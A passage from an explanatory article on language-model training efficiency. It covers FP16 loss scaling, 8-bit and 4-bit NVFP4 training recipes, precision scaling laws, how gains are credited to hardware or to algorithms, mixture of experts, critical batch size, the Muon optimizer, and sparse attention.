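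The other technique was loss scaling. FP16 turns any magnitude below about 2^−24 into zero, and many gradients are that small. To preserve more of them, the software multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass. By the chain rule, this multiplies every gradient by the same constant, which the software divides out before updating the weights. An object detector diverged in FP16 without scaling but matched its FP32 accuracy with a factor of only 8. A language model needed a factor of 128, and without it training went wrong only after 300,000 iterations.

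Five of six image classifiers trained with these techniques matched or slightly exceeded their 32-bit accuracy, and the sixth was 0.01 percentage points lower. None needed new hyperparameters, so matching 32-bit accuracy took almost no extra FLOPs. Individual operations ran 2 to 6 times faster on Volta GPUs when memory or arithmetic bandwidth was the bottleneck, but Narang and colleagues left the speed-up of whole training runs to later work.

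Loss scaling was difficult to use. *Unit Scaling* (2023) points out that choosing the factor can take several full runs, since it may only become clear late in training that a factor is too small. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all the first-layer gradients became zero in FP16, and over a third stayed at zero even with a factor of 65,536. BF16 avoids this problem because its range matches that of FP32. Once chips supported BF16, the number format did what had previously required a training technique.

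### From 16 bits to 8

Loss scaling applies a single scaling factor to the whole model, but an 8-bit format has too little range for this to work when one layer's gradients are thousands of times larger than another's. Early 8-bit methods therefore gave each tensor (each matrix of weights, activations or gradients) its own factor. Outliers are still a problem, because one very large entry in a tensor forces a factor that pushes the small entries toward zero.

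DeepSeek's recipe for its V3 model used much smaller blocks, and NVIDIA followed that approach for the 8-bit baseline in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. Each block of 128 × 128 weights has its own factor, as does each run of 128 activations or gradients, so an outlier affects the scaling of only its own block. The software computes the factors during training and stores them in FP32. NVIDIA used E4M3 for the linear layers, which do most of a model's matrix multiplication, but kept those in the network's first block and last two blocks in BF16.

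This step combined a hardware gain, 8-bit matrix units with twice the peak throughput of 16-bit, with an algorithmic one, fine-grained scaling. The next generation of chips moved part of that scaling into hardware. Blackwell's Tensor Cores read a scaling factor with each block of 32 eight-bit numbers and apply it during the multiplication, whereas earlier chips needed software to handle this.

### From 8 bits to 4

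NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, divides a tensor into blocks of only 16 numbers. Each block has an 8-bit scaling factor, and the whole tensor has another in FP32. The software picks each block's factor so that dividing by it turns the block's largest entry into 6, the largest FP4 value. In a block whose largest entry is 12, the factor is 2, so an entry of 0.4 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. In a block whose largest entry is 0.6, the factor is 0.1, and the same 0.4 becomes exactly 4. With the block factors included, the format takes 4.5 bits per number.

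A rival format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as factors. If the largest entry is 7, the ideal factor is about 1.17, but MXFP4 has to round it up to 2. The largest entry then becomes 3.5, so the value 6 goes unused. Both formats run at the same peak speed on Blackwell.

Smaller blocks were not enough by themselves. NVIDIA's recipe adds four techniques.

- **Stochastic rounding.** Ordinary rounding turns 2.2 into 2 every time, and if many gradients err in the same direction the error accumulates. Stochastic rounding returns 3 with a probability of 20% and 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.2. NVIDIA applies it only to gradients, because it adds noise that hurts the forward pass.
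- **Random Hadamard transforms.** These multiply a group of numbers by an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all equal in size, with random signs. The transform spreads an outlier over its neighbours: a 4 × 4 version turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into four entries of size 4. Applying it to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged. NVIDIA uses it where the backward pass computes the weight gradients.
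- **Square blocks for weights.** The forward pass reads a weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass along its columns. With one-dimensional blocks, the two passes would round the same weights differently, and the gradient would belong to a slightly different function from the one the model computed. Blocks of 16 × 16 give both passes the same rounded weights.
- **Exempt layers.** About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in higher precision.

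NVIDIA tested the recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit baseline for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Removing any one of the four techniques increased the loss, and training diverged when every linear layer was in 4-bit. Blackwell again contributed something beyond speed, a built-in instruction for stochastic rounding to FP4.

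The layers kept in higher precision limit the speed-up. If 15% of the matrix multiplication stays in 16-bit and the rest runs four times as fast, the multiplication as a whole runs at most 1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4) = 2.8 times as fast. Attention, normalization and the optimizer also stay in higher precision, which lowers the overall speed-up further.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, improved this recipe without changing the chip. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, both on 1 trillion tokens. Their main changes were a more accurate way of keeping gradients unbiased and a choice between two scaling factors for each block. They also replaced the square blocks with one-dimensional ones, and the loss improved, so square blocks were less essential than they had seemed. The gap to BF16 shrank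 by 0.24 percentage points on the dense model and 0.36 on the mixture-of-experts model. The exempt layers were still necessary, because the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens without them. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide to which method is best.

### Full-scale runs in 2026

NVIDIA has since used 4-bit training for large released models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token, the larger model's training run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOPs.

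To compare 4-bit training with BF16, NVIDIA branched off from the Ultra run after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched everything to BF16, and trained each branch for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% above the branches on average. This probably understates how much 4-bit training raises loss, because no Ultra was trained in BF16 from the start, and a short stretch in BF16 may not undo the effects of trillions of tokens in 4-bit. In the first two branches, the gap was slightly larger at the end (0.33% and 0.34%) than at the start (0.27% and 0.28%). In the third, it ended at 0.03%, but both versions were diverging by then, so that figure is not evidence that 4-bit training preserves quality.

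Ultra's run diverged twice. The first divergence came after about 8 trillion tokens, when NVIDIA was accumulating the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to speed up communication. Some gradients were so small relative to others that they were lost in BF16's 7 mantissa bits. NVIDIA fixed the problem by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and returning to FP32. The second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens, has no known cause. Switching from 4-bit arithmetic to BF16 didn't stop it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic wasn't sustaining it, though 4-bit training may have done damage earlier. NVIDIA lowered the learning rate early and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

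By the end of Super's training, the weight gradients were exactly zero for 7% of its parameters. In a smaller model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after the same number of tokens. NVIDIA also tried switching Super to 8-bit late in the run. The loss improved but benchmark scores didn't, so NVIDIA used the 4-bit recipe throughout for the final model.

*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit arithmetic to attention and the optimizer, which NVIDIA's recipe leaves in higher precision, though so far only on a model with 3 billion parameters.

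| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit | slightly over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |
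| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | short BF16 branches | under 0.4% on average |

A model can have 4-bit weights without having been trained in 4-bit arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4's developers rounded expert weights to FP4 during post-training but converted them back to FP8 for the computation. This prepares the model to run in 4-bit after release, but the training arithmetic is no faster than in 8-bit.

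### Lower precision as a smaller model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed a formula for what lower precision costs. They trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that a model with N parameters behaves like a smaller one:

loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E, with N_eff = N × f(P) and f(P) ≈ (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of bits, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula includes a cube because weights, activations and attention each lose some accuracy, and the three effects multiply. f(P) approaches 1 as the number of bits increases, so the fifth bit adds a lot and the sixteenth adds almost nothing.

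They also assume that an operation's cost is proportional to its bits:

cost = (6/16) × N × D × P

At 16 bits this is the usual 6ND. For a fixed budget and a fixed amount of data, N × P is constant, so N_eff is proportional to f(P)/P. The best precision is therefore the one with the highest f(P)/P, whatever the budget. The published constants, which differ for weights, activations and attention, give these values:

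| Bits | Effective share of parameters, f(P) | Effective parameters per unit of cost (16-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 83% | 1.67 |
| 7 | 74% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.77 |

The optimum of 7 to 8 bits suggested that 16-bit training uses more precision than it needs and 4-bit training uses too little. But the experiments used models of 30 to 220 million parameters, with checks up to 1.7 billion. They simulated integer formats on H100 chips and rounded values only in the forward pass. Kumar and colleagues present the shape of the law, not its constants, as their result, and there are competing versions of that shape. On held-out runs, a version in which low precision reduces the effective number of parameters explained 82% of the variance, one in which it reduces the effective amount of data explained 74%, and one with both effects explained 84%.

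Later work has kept the idea of an effective parameter count but found a different optimal precision. *QuEST* (2025) uses the same kind of multiplier with a better training method, and finds that about 4 bits beats every higher precision. If a 4-bit operation uses half the resources of an 8-bit one, 4-bit wins as long as f(4) exceeds half of f(8), or 41% on the figures above. f(P) therefore depends on the training method as well as the number of bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses a saturating function of this type for weights.

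*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that results at low precision deviated significantly from the original law, and proposed a replacement that treats exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size separately. This is consistent with NVFP4 and MXFP4 producing different results despite having the same 4-bit elements. The new law also predicts that, at low precision, a model of a given size can get worse if it trains on too much data. The large runs haven't shown this so far, and Ultra's gap was about the same after 10 trillion tokens as after 5 trillion. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), understanding of low-precision scaling is still mostly empirical, and that paper's own theory covers only linear regression.

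### The net gain

The net gain from lower precision is the speed-up of each training step divided by the growth in FLOPs needed to reach the same loss:

net gain = step speed-up / (1 + extra FLOPs)

If a step runs 1.4 times as fast and the run needs 3% more FLOPs, the net gain is 1.4 / 1.03 = 1.36.

A 3% loss gap would take far more than 3% more FLOPs to close, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. NVIDIA measured this with an 8-billion-parameter model. After 1 trillion tokens, the loss was about 2.5% above BF16 with MXFP4 and about 1.5% above it with NVFP4. The MXFP4 version needed 36% more tokens, and so 36% more FLOPs, to match the NVFP4 version's loss.

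At that rate, closing the gap of almost 1.2% that Agrusa and colleagues measured on the dense model would take about 45% more FLOPs. Hu's fastest 4-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter model ran 1.98 times as fast as the 16-bit version. A recipe with that speedup and the dense model's loss gap would have a net gain of only 1.98 / 1.45 = 1.37. With Ultra's gap of 0.4%, the extra FLOPs would be about 13% and the net gain 1.75. These figures are rough because they combine measurements from different models, and because making up one point of loss probably takes more extra FLOPs at larger scale. Still, they suggest that the net gain after adjusting for loss is well below the fourfold rise in peak throughput, and perhaps not far above what 8-bit training already offers.

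Benchmark results are more favourable. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit version, although it did worse on coding (56.7% against 59.5%). If benchmark scores are the target, the extra FLOPs may be close to zero and nearly the whole step speed-up counts. But benchmark scores vary so much between runs that they could easily hide a real drop in quality. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the same recipe three times, MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6 to 10% in relative terms, while the loss varied by less than 0.07%.

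### Three ways to assign the credit

Part of the disagreement over whether to credit hardware or algorithms comes from how studies count FLOPs. An 8-bit FLOP and a 16-bit FLOP differ in how much work they require from a chip and in how much they help the model. If a study counts every operation as one FLOP, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit leaves the FLOP count F unchanged and doubles the throughput P, so it looks like a hardware gain. If the study instead weights operations by their bits, as Kumar and colleagues do, the same switch halves the compute and looks like an algorithmic gain. Studies should therefore report the precision of the FLOPs they count.

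One convention counts the chip's higher peak throughput as a hardware gain and the 3% of extra FLOPs in the example as a small algorithmic loss. Price-performance trends based on each chip's fastest format use this convention. It implies that buying the chip is enough to get the gain, but training would diverge if a developer ran every linear layer in 4-bit with no special method.

Another convention credits the training method, because a developer who already owns Blackwell chips can switch from 16-bit to 4-bit by changing only software, which makes the switch look like a systems gain. Hardware progress would then be measured at a fixed precision. But the method does not speed up arithmetic on chips without 4-bit units. Kumar and colleagues simulated all of their low-precision formats on H100s and got no speedup.

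The remaining convention credits both jointly:

| | Without the 4-bit method | With the 4-bit method |
|---|---|---|
| Chip without 4-bit units | 1 | 1 |
| Chip with 4-bit units | 1 (training falls back to 16-bit) | 1.36 |

Whichever advance comes second, hardware or algorithmic, seems to produce the entire gain. Averaging over the two possible orders, which economists call the Shapley value, attributes half of the logarithmic gain to each advance, or a factor of about 1.17 each.

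The choice can reverse a headline. Suppose that over some period chips become 2 times faster at fixed precision, recipes reduce FLOPs by a factor of 1.5, and a switch of precision adds a net 1.36. The total is about 4.1, and the shares in logarithms are:

| Convention | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the chip | 71% | 29% |
| Credit the method | 49% | 51% |
| Credit both equally | 60% | 40% |

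A study that credited the chip with the higher peak and the method with the same speed-up would count it twice.

The joint convention best describes the first use of a new format, and splitting the gain equally between hardware and algorithms is as defensible as any other split. Because this is still a convention, it is clearest to report precision as a separate item. A permanent boundary between hardware and algorithmic gains is also hard to draw, since BF16 made loss scaling unnecessary and Blackwell took over the handling of block factors.

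Later improvements are easier to assign because usually only the chip or only the method changes. Going from the GB200 to the GB300 raises the 4-bit peak from four to six times the 16-bit rate. With 15% of the matrix multiplication still in 16-bit, this hardware gain raises the upper limit on the speed-up from 2.8 to 3.4 times. The better recipe from Agrusa and colleagues runs on the same chip and lowers the loss by 0.24 to 0.36 percentage points. By NVIDIA's estimate that each point is equivalent to 36% more tokens, this is a FLOP-efficiency gain of roughly 1.08 to 1.12 times.

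## What cuts the operations needed for a given loss, and when does that fail to save time?

The number of FLOPs in a training run is the product of two quantities:

F = FLOPs per token × tokens

Some methods lower one factor and leave the other alone. Others raise one factor in order to lower the other by more.

| Source of the gain | FLOPs per token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better architecture | little changed | fewer |
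| Better optimizer | slightly more | fewer |
| Smaller model, more text | far fewer | more |
| Mixture of experts, same active parameters | little changed | fewer |
| Sparse attention | fewer | the same or more |
| Better data | unchanged | fewer, for a given benchmark score |

Developers can also convert a saving in tokens into a saving in FLOPs per token. If a new architecture learns more from each token, they can shrink the model until it is only as good as the old one.

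### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

With a fixed compute budget, training a larger model means training it on less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Researchers later traced the earlier error to using small test models, not counting all their parameters, and fixing the length of the learning-rate warm-up.

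Gundlach and colleagues calculate the value of this correction from DeepMind's fitted formula:

loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The last term is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is because text is partly unpredictable.

With 10^23 FLOPs, the older rule gives a model with 222 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, for a loss of about 2.12. By the same loss formula, a model with 6 billion parameters reaches that loss after 384 billion tokens. The smaller model uses 37 times fewer FLOPs per token and 5 times as many tokens, so its training run needs 7.3 times fewer FLOPs.

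The gain is only about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOPs, because the two rules give similar models at that scale and diverge at larger ones. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the older rule, but for many models there is no public record of how they chose the size.

### Why small improvements don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they replaced one component at a time in a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older one. After each change, they retuned the learning rate and measured the extra compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

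| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

Next they reverted the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older-style transformer, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7×, while the measured gain was 7.9×.

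The proposed explanation is that a component's effect depends on the others in the model. An old component can do more harm in a modern model than it did in the model it came from, so replacing a single modern component with an older one exaggerates the modern one's importance. The figures also depend on the method. Fitting curves to many runs gives 1.33× and 7.9×, while comparing individual training curves gives 2.7× and 5.9×. With both methods, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains.

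### Gains that grow with compute

A gain of 7.9× is tiny next to the roughly 20,000-fold improvement in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They fitted a power law to the best loss each family reached with compute C:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

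The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later improvements reduce the compute needed for a given loss by a roughly constant factor. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. At equal loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so the ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

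Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, the fits give the following breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including 2× for mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the logarithmic gain. At a budget of 10^16 FLOPs, the same accounting gives a total gain of perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to a decade of Moore's law. So whether algorithms or hardware have improved faster depends on the size of the training run.

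The measured efficiency gain also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. In a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical except that each uses more compute than the last, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to dense transformers.

### How far to trust small runs

The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOPs, so the 2023 figure extends a fitted line across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI objects in its newsletter that the scale-dependence found in small runs might change at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the exponents matter by widening or narrowing the gap between them by 25%. If the curves must pass through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of their paper gave 6,930×, about twice the present figure.

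The share due to scale-dependent changes is more stable than the total. It remained a majority throughout these tests.

The LSTM baseline also raises doubts. It had a single layer, which beat two layers at every size tested, and all models read sequences of only 128 tokens. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers at scale but have hardly studied LSTMs this way, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

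A constant 2× probably understates the gain from mixture of experts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), based on more than 300 trained models, finds that the advantage over dense models grows as a power law with compute, and reports a gain of over 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites this alongside another estimate of 20× at only 10^20 FLOPs. Both sources show the gain growing, though their estimates of its size differ widely. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the 2023 total to about 11,800× if the gain could simply be multiplied with the others, which the ablations give reason to doubt.

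Small runs can also exaggerate gains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together. It classed each as equally helpful at any scale, but the combined gain in FLOPs was 3.5× for a model with about 50 million parameters and only 1.8× for one with 110 million.

### Better data, and better at what?

Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because they had no reliable way to measure it. An experiment published in September 2026 compared data directly with model recipes. It used a representative public recipe and text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOPs. The models were scored on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

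Switching from the text collection OpenWebText (2019) to UltraFineWeb (2025) gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0×. Switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, gave 3.7×. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

These gains don't multiply either. Measured together, they came to 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give 44×.

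The 12.0× is a gain in test scores, and it can't be used as a reduction in the FLOPs needed to reach a given loss. Loss depends on which text the model has to predict. Suppose one model trains on a mixture of textbooks and forum posts and reaches a loss of 2.8 on textbooks and 3.2 on forum posts. A second model trains on textbooks alone and gets 2.6 and 3.5. The second will probably do better on science questions, but its average loss on an equal mixture of the two is higher, at 3.05 against 3.0. Scoring each model on text like its own training data doesn't make the losses comparable, because some text is easier to predict.

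Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite work in which a quality filter improved benchmark scores but not the loss on high-quality text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise predicts that better data will improve benchmarks and applications more than perplexity. The choice of benchmark matters too. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText in the September experiment, perhaps because OLMES hardly tests those subjects.

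Gains from filtering may also shrink as compute grows. Mohri and colleagues compared training on 670 million tokens of raw web text with training on filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. They repeated the text as often as it helped. At low compute the raw text gave the worst results, but for models of 330 million parameters or more it eventually beat every filtered version. Larger models have more capacity to spare for poor text and can learn something from it.

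Even the biggest runs are far from this reversal. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full 240-trillion-token web crawl would overtake training on a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOPs, about 150,000 times the compute used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Below that scale, filtering still helps, though probably less than it does in small models.

### When fewer FLOPs run more slowly

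Cutting the FLOPs needed for training shortens it only if the chips' achieved throughput doesn't fall by as large a proportion. A method that halves both the FLOPs and the throughput leaves training time unchanged.

The image classifiers EfficientNet and ShuffleNet are designed to use few FLOPs, and both rely on depthwise convolutions. An ordinary convolution computes each output channel from every input channel, while a depthwise one computes it from a single input channel. A "pointwise" layer then mixes the channels. With 256 channels and 3 × 3 filters, an ordinary convolution takes about 1.18 million FLOPs per image position, while the depthwise and pointwise layers together take about 136,000, or 8.7 times fewer.

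The amount of data moved doesn't fall along with the FLOPs. In 16-bit, each layer still reads 256 numbers and writes 256 numbers per position, for a total of 1,024 bytes. The ordinary convolution does 1,152 FLOPs per byte, above the A100's threshold of 156, so arithmetic limits its speed. The depthwise layer does only 4.5 FLOPs per byte and the pointwise layer 128, so memory limits both. By the roofline rule, the pair can run at most 3.7 times as fast as the ordinary convolution, which is less than half the reduction in FLOPs.

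Approximate attention can also reduce operations without saving time. It skips some of the comparisons between tokens or replaces them with estimates that take less computation, but the remaining operations often use data scattered across memory. When Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, they noted that many approximate methods had failed to run faster in practice. Skipping comparisons can also slow learning. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, sparse attention needed about twice as many steps as full attention to reach the same loss. In their larger model, FlashAttention, which computes attention exactly, cut training from 484 minutes to 320 without changing the number of steps.

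### Mixture of experts

*OLMoE* (2024) compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model that has the same number of active parameters, both trained on 130 billion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 64 experts in each layer and used 8 for each token. It matched the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens, and therefore about a third of the FLOPs. But it processed only 23,600 tokens per second per chip, roughly two-thirds of the dense model's rate, so it still needed about half the time to reach that performance.

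Part of the slowdown comes from loading weights. In a dense layer, every weight a chip loads is used for all the tokens in the batch. A 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes and does 2 FLOPs per token in the forward pass, so the FLOPs per byte equal the number of tokens. On a B200, arithmetic rather than weight loading becomes the limit at about 281 tokens. If each token uses 4 of 128 experts, each expert processes one token in 32 on average, so the chip needs a batch of about 9,000 tokens to reach the same point. These figures count only the weights, and moving the tokens adds more traffic.

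Coordination between chips also takes time, because they have to send tokens to whichever chip holds the chosen experts and send the results back, and because some experts get more tokens than others. The time needed to update the weights and synchronize gradients is also proportional to the total number of parameters, including those most tokens never use.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this depends on software. The team added experts while keeping the active parameters nearly fixed, and measured speed on eight B300 chips. Their older software, built for dense models, slowed down as the model grew because it gathered all of a layer's weights from other chips for every small batch, including weights the batch didn't use. The new software leaves the experts in place and moves the tokens, and it kept most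 of its dense-model speed. The test assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work more evenly than real training does.

On a full-size model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the new software reached 858 useful teraFLOP/s per B300 in 8-bit precision. Running communication and computation at the same time helped less than expected, because it sometimes slowed the computation by more than it saved.

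Mixture of experts has so far kept an advantage despite these overheads. Du, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training*, argue that comparing models by FLOPs or active parameters unfairly favours mixture of experts because neither measure includes communication. When they compared models by the time each training step takes, mixture of experts still did better than dense models at all three sizes tested, from 6.4 to 29.6 billion parameters.

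### Larger batches and the critical batch size

At each step, the optimizer averages the gradient over a batch of tokens. A larger batch provides work for more chips and gives each chip larger matrices to multiply, which raises utilization. It also makes the gradient less noisy, but beyond some point, reducing the noise further hardly improves the step.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the trade-off with two formulas, where B is the batch size:

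tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B / B_crit)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit / B)

B_crit is the critical batch size. A run at that size needs twice the minimum tokens and twice the minimum steps.

| Batch size | Tokens, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the critical size | 1.25× | 5× |
| The critical size | 2× | 2× |
| Four times the critical size | 5× | 1.25× |

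If a developer moves from the first row to the second with four times as many chips and the same utilization, training is 2.5 times faster but costs 1.6 times as much, because F rises by 60%. On the original cluster, the larger batch would save time only if it raised utilization by more than 60%. Moving from the second row to the third, with another fourfold increase in chips, makes training only 1.6 times faster and costs 2.5 times as much.

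The critical batch size grows during training as the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues' fit puts it at about 1 million tokens for a loss of 3 and 2.5 million for a loss of 2.5. This growth is one reason large models can use large clusters. Tao and colleagues point out that knowing the critical batch size isn't enough to set the learning rate for a larger batch. A poorly chosen rate can waste tokens even below the critical size.

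### Muon spends FLOPs to save steps

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, adjusts the size of the update separately for each parameter. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole. That update is usually strong in a few directions and weak in many others. Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them, which speeds up learning in the weak directions.

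Computing this exactly would be expensive, so Muon uses an approximation called the Newton–Schulz iteration. It first scales the matrix so that no direction is stronger than 1. It then applies a fixed formula five times, which changes the strength s of each direction as follows:

s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A direction with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A direction that starts five times as strong, at 0.5, ends at 0.77, so the two finish nearly equal.

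Each application takes three matrix multiplications, so five applications to an n × n matrix take about 30n³ FLOPs. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B FLOPs. The five applications therefore increase the FLOPs by a fraction of 5n/B, or about 1% for a width of 8,192 and a batch of 4 million tokens.

Muon's overhead is much higher for small models and batches. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with AdamW on a single A100, using batches of 4,096 tokens. The last two columns compare the average loss over training.

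| Language model | Muon's throughput, relative to AdamW | Same data | Same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7 million parameters | 38% | Muon ahead by 3.3% | AdamW ahead by 7.0% |
| 33.6 million parameters | 47% | Muon ahead by 4.5% | AdamW ahead by 3.4% |

In the larger model, the Newton–Schulz steps add only about 15% to the FLOPs, yet Muon took 56% of the training time, compared with 9% for AdamW. Most of the slowdown must therefore come from low utilization, probably because the matrices are too small to use the chip fully. Akhtar and colleagues used Muon's reference code and warn against applying the result to larger models or faster software. In a single run, using three Newton–Schulz steps instead of five saved 22% of the time and raised the average loss by only 0.7%. On two image tasks, Muon performed better even at equal time, because the model learned so much more from the same data.

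At larger scale, Newton–Schulz adds little to the time per step. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) reports that it took 8.8% of each step for a 1-billion-parameter model. A variant of Muon in the same paper adds an operation with far fewer FLOPs than Newton–Schulz, but this operation took almost as long (7.4%) because its kernel was unoptimized. *DMuon* (2026) divides the Newton–Schulz work among chips and overlaps it with the rest of training, which brings the average step to within 2% of AdamW's time.

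Estimates of how many steps Muon saves differ. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that it needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, an advantage that holds or grows with larger batches. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that matrix-based optimizers such as Muon give a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.4× below 1 billion parameters, but only 1.1× at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) instead finds a steady speed-up of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the learning rate and related settings are adjusted correctly for model size. With the wrong settings, the gain quickly vanishes, so the apparent decline may be partly due to tuning.

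Whether a small FLOP-efficiency gain is useful depends on how much it reduces throughput. If Muon needs 10% fewer tokens, training would be 1.11× faster at unchanged throughput. An 8.8% loss of throughput would reduce that speed-up to 1.01×, while a 2% overhead would leave 1.09×. These figures combine different models and chips, but they suggest that better software can make a FLOP-efficiency gain useful when it would otherwise save almost no time.

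### Sparse attention designed for the chip

Hardware-aligned sparse attention is meant to cut FLOPs without lowering utilization. The best-known version is a 2025 design by Yuan and colleagues at DeepSeek. It divides the context into blocks of neighbouring tokens and computes a short summary of each. It then compares each new token with the summaries, picks the most relevant blocks and runs ordinary attention on those. It also always includes the most recent tokens.

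Choosing whole blocks may include some irrelevant tokens, but a chip can load a block in one continuous read and process it with its matrix units. Several attention heads also share the same choice of blocks. A single head processing one token does only about 1 FLOP per byte of keys and values loaded, but 16 heads using the same data do about 16 FLOPs per byte. The model trains with this form of attention from the start, so it can learn to work with the restriction.

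Sanderson and colleagues convert cited speed-ups of 9.0× for the forward pass and 6.0× for the backward pass into a compute-equivalent gain of about 7×. That conversion is doubtful because the speed-ups come from measured times for the attention step alone, at a context of 64,000 tokens, and so combine the cut in FLOPs with the speed of the kernel. Sanderson and colleagues give FlashAttention a compute-equivalent gain of only 1× because it saves time rather than FLOPs.

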